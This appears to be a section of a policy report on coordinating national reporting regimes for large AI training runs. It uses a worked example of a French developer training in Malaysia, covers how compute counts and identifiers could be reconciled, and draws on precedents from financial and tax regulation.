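None of this evidence measures the effect of a reporting duty on training runs. The Chinese companies in Southeast Asia were banned from buying the chips they wanted, so they had to go abroad or use worse ones. Data-transfer laws can make a whole way of doing business illegal. For a training-run notice, a developer only has to provide a compute estimate and a short explanation.

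In the running example, the cluster costs about $1.8 million a day to rent. If moving to another country left it idle for a week, the developer would lose nearly $13 million. That is far more than the notices would cost, so saving money would be a poor reason to move.

But the paperwork may not be the main burden, since a developer may also fear leaks, later restrictions or, in the EU, the safety obligations that come with a notice. Low average rates of evasion are also only partly reassuring, because if malicious customers are among those that leave, as Heim and colleagues expect, a few of them could defeat the purpose of the rule without visibly changing where data centres go.

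### How much the United States could cover alone

The figures support the view that the country supplying the chips could do a lot on its own. According to Pilz and colleagues, 75% of AI supercomputing capacity is on US territory, where the United States could regulate it. If American companies also operate 56% of the capacity outside the United States and China, as they do among the AI projects in Richardson and colleagues' data, the total rises to about 81%. It could exceed 85% only if American companies also ran machines in China. These numbers are close to the 76 to 80% that Richardson and colleagues reached by a different method, but all of them rest on limited data.

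American export law extends further. Every AI project whose chips Richardson and colleagues could identify used American designs. The researchers suggest that authority over operators may become more important if other countries find substitutes for these chips.

The United States has the authority to regulate large training runs but currently imposes no general duty to report them. Because it also has the most AI computing, it is an obvious place for companies to go to avoid a reporting duty elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that the Trump administration's deregulation may attract AI companies for this reason. An agreement among all the other host countries would cover only about a quarter of AI supercomputing, or about a tenth without China.

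### What a group of host states would add

If the United States adopted a rule for its own territory and companies, other host countries would add fairly little coverage. On the same assumptions, including every other country except China would raise coverage from about 81% to 85%. Even if American companies had no operations abroad, these countries would add only 10 percentage points.

Their contribution is larger considering where an evasive customer would go. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs fewer than a fifth as many chips as Colossus had in early 2025, so a country with a very small share of the world's compute could host one. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects without a known American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. South Korea has local cloud companies such as KT Cloud and NHN Cloud alongside the American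 ones, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A South Korean law could directly require the local companies' records, while the United States would have to rely on its leverage over their chips. This supports an international agreement and suggests that it could start with a few well-chosen host countries.

Host countries can also make American claims easier to enforce. If Malaysia agreed that an American provider could send its usage records to another government, the provider could comply with both American and Malaysian law.

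A government that wants usage records from a data centre on its territory will often have to ask a foreign company for them. Companies from the host country accounted for only 11% of the investment value in Richardson and colleagues' data, although many operators were unknown. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* lists Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that have opened or announced cloud regions in Malaysia, and Google among those in Indonesia. The host government can still require the records because the data centre is on its territory, but a company with sites in a dozen countries can build its next one elsewhere.

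Neither American rules nor an agreement with other host countries would cover Chinese operators' machines inside China, which has between 5 and 15% of the world's AI compute, depending on the measure. A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia or Singapore is subject to the host country's law and usually to American export law. If it trains the same model in China, other governments can learn about it only through Beijing's cooperation or their own intelligence services.

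## How national reporting regimes could be made to work together

Outside China, governments could check a developer's account of a large training run against other documents, most of which companies already produce. Under the rules of December 2026, those documents go to different offices, record different quantities and have no shared identifier for the run.

### A French run in Malaysia

Suppose a French developer rents 76,000 H100s for 90 days in a Malaysian data centre operated by an American company. At the 34% utilisation assumed earlier, the run takes 2×10^26 FLOP. The developer tests the model for another three months, then releases it in the EU, California and South Korea.

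| When | Event | Who receives a report | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A supplier ships chips to the site | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Products shipped |
| Before the run | The developer estimates its compute | The European Commission's AI Office, within two weeks | 2.0×10^26 FLOP and the method of estimation |
| Days 1 to 90 | Training | Nobody | Nothing |
| Days 91 to 180 | Testing and internal use | California Office of Emergency Services, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use |
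| Day 180 | Release in California | The public | Transparency report |
| After risk-management work | Release in South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT, if the model meets Korea's other conditions | Results of risk management |

According to Katten, the exporter files the shipping report, which is due by the first business day of the month after each transaction. If the chips were already in Malaysia when the US rule took effect on 19 November, there would presumably be no report. France is not on the list of restricted countries, so the French tenant would normally pass the supplier's customer checks.

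Malaysia may learn less than the United States. Under its planned law, officials would learn how many controlled chips the site has and how much electricity it uses, but not the size of any training run. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani says that US authorities may check buyers more thoroughly if the buyers' customers are from outside the United States. Malaysian officials might therefore first hear of the French tenant from US authorities.

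France has no automatic right to the notice, because the AI Act makes the Commission the sole supervisor of general-purpose models. In California, the developer must publish another transparency report if it releases a substantially modified version, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Most of the duplication concerns risk. The developer has to tell the AI Office, the Californian public and the Korean ministry how it assessed and reduced the model's dangers, using a different document for each. If the model caused a serious incident, the developer would report it separately to the AI Office and to California, by different deadlines.

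But no authority hears about the run from anyone except the developer. The American company has billed 164 million chip-hours and sends the bill only to its customer. At peak speed, those chip-hours would amount to about 5.9×10^26 FLOP. An official with both the bill and the notice could divide the declared compute by this figure and get 34%, a plausible utilisation rate. If the developer had declared 6×10^25 FLOP, the result would be about 10%. That would not prove the developer had lied, because reinforcement learning can run at such a rate, but the official would know what to ask. No authority can make this comparison today, because the AI Office has the notice but, like every government, lacks the bill.

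### Agreeing what to count

The EU, California and South Korea all use cumulative training compute, but they define it differently. The EU includes the compute used to generate synthetic data if the developer keeps that data private, while California's definition does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9×10^25 FLOP for a model's pre-training and reinforcement learning, plus 2×10^25 to generate private synthetic data. The total under the EU's method is 1.1×10^26. If California leaves out the compute for synthetic data, the model falls below the state's threshold of 10^26.

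Governments could negotiate a single definition, or they could ask developers to list each kind of compute separately and let each country add up what its law counts. The French developer might report 1.1×10^26 FLOP for pre-training, 6×10^25 for reinforcement learning, 10^25 for other fine-tuning and 2×10^25 for synthetic data. The EU would count 2.0×10^26, and California would count 1.8×10^26 if it excluded synthetic data. A country that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would count 1.1×10^26. The list would also need entries for compute inherited from another company's weights and for any parent model used in distillation.

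Even a list needs some common definitions. If companies train a model further on its best attempts from reinforcement learning, one company might report the compute used to generate those attempts under reinforcement learning and another under synthetic data. Regulators would have to agree on which entry to use and make sure nobody counted the same operations twice. They would also need a common margin of error, since a figure within the EU's 30% allowance might look false elsewhere.

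According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, including that of a frontier model, to align them with any federal or international usage. Reviewers could use an agreed list of compute categories for this purpose.

### Converting chip speed into operations

The US remote-access rule is harder to reconcile with the others because it measures how fast a restricted customer's chips could work, in total processing performance (TPP). An official can convert this into operations:

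**operations = (aggregate TPP ÷ bit length) × 10^12 × utilisation × seconds**

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the chips' speed in trillions of operations per second. The US threshold of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, is 7.5×10^17 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. In a year at 40% utilisation, chips at that threshold would perform about 9.5×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

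The two thresholds look almost equivalent, but only because the example lasts a year.

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Above the US capacity threshold? | Above the EU compute threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 H100s for a week | 12.7 million | 1.9×10^23 | Yes | No |
| 758 H100s for a year | 12.0 million | 9.5×10^24 | Yes, barely | No, barely |
| 700 H100s for three years | 11.1 million | 2.6×10^25 | No | Yes, if it all goes into one model |

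The week-long customer performs a fiftieth of the computation needed to reach the EU threshold, but rents more than enough capacity to reach the US one. The three-year customer exceeds the EU threshold but falls below the US one. The number format also affects which thresholds a customer reaches. With 8-bit numbers, the one-year rental would produce about 1.9×10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation, nearly twice the EU threshold, although its TPP would not change.

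The rules also differ in scope, since the American count covers one data centre or linked group and the European count covers one model. No fixed conversion factor can turn one count into the other. A provider's record would have to include the type and number of chips, the hours, the customer and, where the provider knows them, the number format and measured utilisation. Each government could then calculate its own figure.

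Many operators outside the United States will need much of this record for the American rule. Katten advises them to track the compute they allocate to each customer group across linked sites and to get customers to state in writing what they will use it for, including model training. But operators need only the number of chips to track TPP, so they may see no reason to add up the hours.

The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster consider the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for industry to raise. A foreign regulator could also comment and ask that operators report chip-hours. This would add little work for operators, since they bill by the hour, but the bureau might see no export-control reason to agree.

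### Names that match

Two records of the same run are of little use if nobody can tell that they describe the same run. Companies already have a common identifier, the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after struggling during the 2008 financial crisis to work out which parts of failing banks owed money to whom. The public entry for each code normally names the company's parent. If the French developer rented through a Malaysian subsidiary, an official could use the code to trace the subsidiary to its French parent.

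Compute clusters have no equivalent of the International Maritime Organization number, which stays with a ship when its owner, name or flag changes. A cluster changes more than a ship does, because operators add and replace chips, so each registry entry would need dates and a current chip count. Malaysia may be a good place to start. The Straits Times reported that Malaysian officials want the names of Nvidia's data-centre customers partly to create records in a public registry.

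The run also needs its own number, because a customer may have several jobs at one provider or split one job among several. The authority that receives the developer's notice could issue the number, and the developer would give it to each provider before work began. The number would stay the same if reinforcement learning moved to another cluster months later.

In 2014, European financial regulators began requiring both sides of a derivatives contract to report it using the same transaction code. Companies often reported different codes or conflicting details, so regulators could not match the reports. For AI training runs, it would be safer to have one authority issue each run's identification number than to expect the developer and its compute provider to agree on one.

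A dishonest developer could get a separate number for each half of a split run, or not ask for one. To catch this, Heim and Egan suggest "private set intersection", a method of finding the names that appear on two lists without revealing the rest. In one version, two providers each scramble their customers' codes with their own secret key, exchange lists, and scramble the list they receive. The order of scrambling does not affect the result, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same scrambled code on each. The other entries remain unreadable.

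Under Heim and Egan's proposal, a provider would learn only that a customer close to the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. They caution that the arrangement would have to comply with antitrust law. The method also depends on the company codes. If the French developer rented from one provider under its own name and from another through its subsidiary, the entries would not match unless both providers used the parent's code.

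### One form and a lead authority

If regulators used the same categories and names, they could design one form. Its core would list the developer and its parent, the run number, the compute in each category, the planned dates, and the clusters and providers involved. National annexes would cover everything else. The EU annex might include an argument that the model poses no systemic risk, while South Korea's would include the results of risk management. The provider would complete a much shorter form with the same run number and its own count of chip-hours.

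The developer would send the core form to a lead authority, which would forward it to the others. For a French company, the AI Office is the obvious choice. Under the EU's data protection law, a company similarly deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. Many American technology companies chose Ireland, and other regulators complained that the Irish authority was slow and lenient. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million. After other regulators objected, a European board told it to reconsider, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million.

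A lead authority has less room for leniency when forwarding a form than when setting a fine, but it could still delay sending the form. Regulators could agree on a deadline of two working days and let any regulator that had not received the form by then ask the developer for it directly.

American developers are a bigger problem, because no federal office receives notices of their training runs. The AI Office could act as lead for any developer that plans to sell in the EU, which would cover most of the large American companies. This would work administratively, but other governments would learn about American training runs from Brussels while Washington had no formal role, and the current US administration would probably object.

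### Passing the form on

Article 78 of the AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission could therefore negotiate an arrangement with South Korea and send the French developer's notice to the regulator there. California would probably need to change its law before it could send incident reports to the Commission, since SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the recipients.

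An exchange agreement would have to specify how the receiving government may use the information. A reasonable agreement would limit use to supervising AI safety, rule out use for trade policy or economic intelligence, and require the sender's consent before anyone passed the information on. It would also let members stop sending information to a country that broke the terms. Deleting the developer's name from a French report, for example, would offer little protection, because very few French companies could pay for a run of 2×10^26 FLOP.

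Mutual recognition goes further than exchange, since one government accepts a filing made under another's law and asks for nothing more. This is easiest when the filing was made under the stricter law. South Korea could accept an EU notice as proof of a model's compute, because every model above Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The EU could not rely on Korean filings, since these would leave out models between the two thresholds. Compute figures are much easier to recognise than risk assessments, because governments may disagree about which dangers matter.

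### What finance and tax authorities have managed

Governments already coordinate their anti-money-laundering rules, which Heim and colleagues cite as a precedent for using private companies as regulatory intermediaries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets the standards for these rules. Assessors from other member countries review each country's laws and enforcement, and the FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. The FATF has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

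Banks send reports of suspicious transactions to their national financial intelligence unit. Since 1995 the Egmont Group, now an association of more than 170 units, has helped them exchange information. A unit may use what it receives only for the agreed purpose and needs the sender's permission to share it further. In 2017 the group suspended Nigeria's unit over its lack of independence and its handling of confidential information. Nigeria passed a law making the unit independent, and the group lifted the suspension in 2018. This is encouraging for a compute agreement because it shows that an association of regulators can enforce confidentiality without a court.

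In its 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws. But 97% of the countries it had assessed received low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering in practice. A country could likewise pass a compute-reporting law without having anyone who can understand the reports.

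Banks also report too much. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that authorities in the EU followed up only about 10% of such reports. Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) explains why higher fines can make this worse. A bank is fined for failing to report a guilty customer but loses little by reporting an innocent one, so it reports both, and investigators can no longer tell which reports the bank thinks are important. Compute providers would face the same incentive if the law required them to report "suspicious" training. A reporting threshold set at a fixed number of chip-hours would leave less to their judgement.

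Tax authorities exchange data under a fixed rule. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, banks find out where their customers are resident for tax. Each year they report foreign residents' balances and income to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the customers' countries of residence. Under a similar rule for training runs, an American compute provider would report a French developer's chip-hours to the US government, which would pass them to the European Union.

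The first countries exchanged data in 2017, three years after the OECD published the standard. They could move this quickly partly because a treaty on mutual assistance in tax matters already existed. They also used one file format and one transmission system, and the OECD's experts reviewed each country's data security before that country received any data. In 2023 tax authorities exchanged information on about 134 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion, by the OECD's count.

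Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimated that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by 11.5%. They also found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which has not joined. The United States instead has its own law, under which foreign banks must report American customers or lose 30% of certain payments from the country. The parallel with AI chips is close, because in both cases the United States gets information from abroad by using its control of something everyone needs, and remains a possible refuge from other countries' reporting rules.

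Securities regulators use a more modest arrangement. In 2002 their international organisation, IOSCO, introduced a memorandum under which a regulator investigating fraud can ask another for bank, broker and ownership records. It is not legally binding, but a regulator can sign only after showing that its domestic law lets it obtain and share those records. Several countries changed their laws to qualify. About 130 regulators have signed. Signatories made 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s.

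| System | What members exchange | Legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF and Egmont Group | Reports of suspicious transactions | National law and non-binding standards | Too many reports, poor enforcement |
| Common Reporting Standard | Account data, every year | Treaty and agreements between tax authorities | The United States is outside |
| IOSCO memorandum | Records, on request | Non-binding memorandum | Requests depend on a prior suspicion |

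The tax system seems the best template for routine compute reports, because it relies on a number and the exchange is automatic. The IOSCO memorandum would suit follow-up questions, such as whether a provider's measurements support the utilisation a developer claimed. The compute versions of both would be small by comparison, covering roughly 70 models a year based on Epoch AI's middle forecast.

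### Certifying countries

An exchange agreement covers only the countries that join it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification as a way to deal with the rest. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify countries whose laws and regulators meet them. National regulators would continue to supervise companies.

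Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues took the idea partly from civil aviation, where an international body audits governments' safety oversight and a country can refuse flights from countries with poor oversight. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would similarly make chip imports depend on certification.

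If Malaysia were uncertified, the French developer could not train there and then sell the model in a member country. The developer would have a reason to rent compute elsewhere, and the American provider would have a reason to ask Malaysia to pass the necessary law. Malaysia could keep its own regulator and write its own rules, provided they met the minimum.

The FATF's experience suggests that this pressure can be strong. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF put a country on its increased-monitoring list. But large countries face less of this pressure. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, yet never put it on that list.

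The same problem would be worse for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of AI supercomputing capacity and designs most of the chips, so other countries could hardly punish it by withholding chips. They could ban its AI products but would lose access to many of the best models and probably face retaliation. Certification could bring in countries such as Malaysia or Thailand if the United States supported it. Without American support, it would mostly put pressure on countries that have little of the world's compute.

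Certifiers would also have to find out whether a country's oversight works. They could easily inspect its law and registry, but to learn whether officials would catch a false report, they would need to compare some real reports with providers' bills. That would again require governments to share confidential information.

### Existing footholds

The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for reporting on it. Companies answer a common questionnaire, including questions about how they assess risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, took part in the first round.

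The framework shows that companies from several countries will fill in the same form. But they describe their general practices and do not report particular training runs, and the OECD does not verify what they write. Compute providers have no separate form. The OECD could add a confidential section with the core questions about large runs, though companies might then be less willing to volunteer. The framework may be more useful as a shared annex on risk management, which would spare the French developer from writing much the same account for Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul.

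Governments' technical institutes also have a network. Ten members, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, started it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested models together, and found in early exercises that small differences in method could change the results. They could also compare their methods for counting compute, for example by having several institutes calculate the total for the same hypothetical training run.

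The network has no power to demand reports, and neither China nor Malaysia was among its founding members. Several of the institutes are research bodies that rely on companies' cooperation, so they could more easily write a counting standard than handle legally required notices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that an international agency could grow out of the network, though the network's new name implies a more modest focus on measurement.

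Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents, provided the federal requirements are at least as strict. A developer can then tell the office that it will comply with the federal requirements instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

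California's clause covers incidents but not training runs, and it accepts only federal rules. A report to the EU's AI Office would not count, even if it contained everything California required. The same method could work for foreign filings, but the legislature would have to let the state office designate foreign laws as well, and that office would need a guarantee that it could get a copy of the report.

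### What needs a treaty

Regulators could do much of this work without new powers from any legislature, including agreeing on categories of compute, a conversion method, company codes and a common form. The Commission can change its guidelines, for example, and the institutes' network could publish a counting standard. Companies might use the common form voluntarily at first because it would save them work.

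Exchanging confidential notices requires suitable domestic law in each jurisdiction and a memorandum between the regulators. The memorandum need not be a treaty, as the IOSCO arrangement shows. Mutual recognition usually requires legislation too, since a regulator cannot waive a legal duty unless the law allows it.

American states cannot make treaties, but they can cooperate with foreign governments. California and Quebec linked their markets for carbon emission permits, and in 2020 a federal court rejected the first Trump administration's argument that the arrangement was unconstitutional. An agreement by California to exchange AI reports with the EU might face a similar challenge, and a court could find that information about advanced AI is more closely related to national security than carbon permits are.

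A treaty becomes more useful when governments want providers to report automatically despite conflicting secrecy laws, as they did for tax. Certification backed by trade penalties would probably need a treaty too, partly because an import ban could otherwise break existing trade agreements. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has put pressure on countries for decades without a treaty of its own, but its members respond to its lists mainly by telling their banks to be more careful.

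For the French run, the AI Office could get the American company's figures more simply by asking the developer to authorise its compute provider to send the Office a statement of chip-hours directly. Auditors often do something similar when they ask a company's bank, with the company's permission, to confirm its balance to them. The developer's consent would remove most of the confidentiality problem, and the Office would not need authority over the provider or the building in Malaysia.

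The Commission could start by inviting developers to submit such statements voluntarily, though requiring one with every notice might need a change to the AI Act. The developer would still choose which providers to name, so the AI Office would also need customer codes to be matched between providers to find any the developer had left out. A company that never plans to sell in Europe would have no reason to consent.
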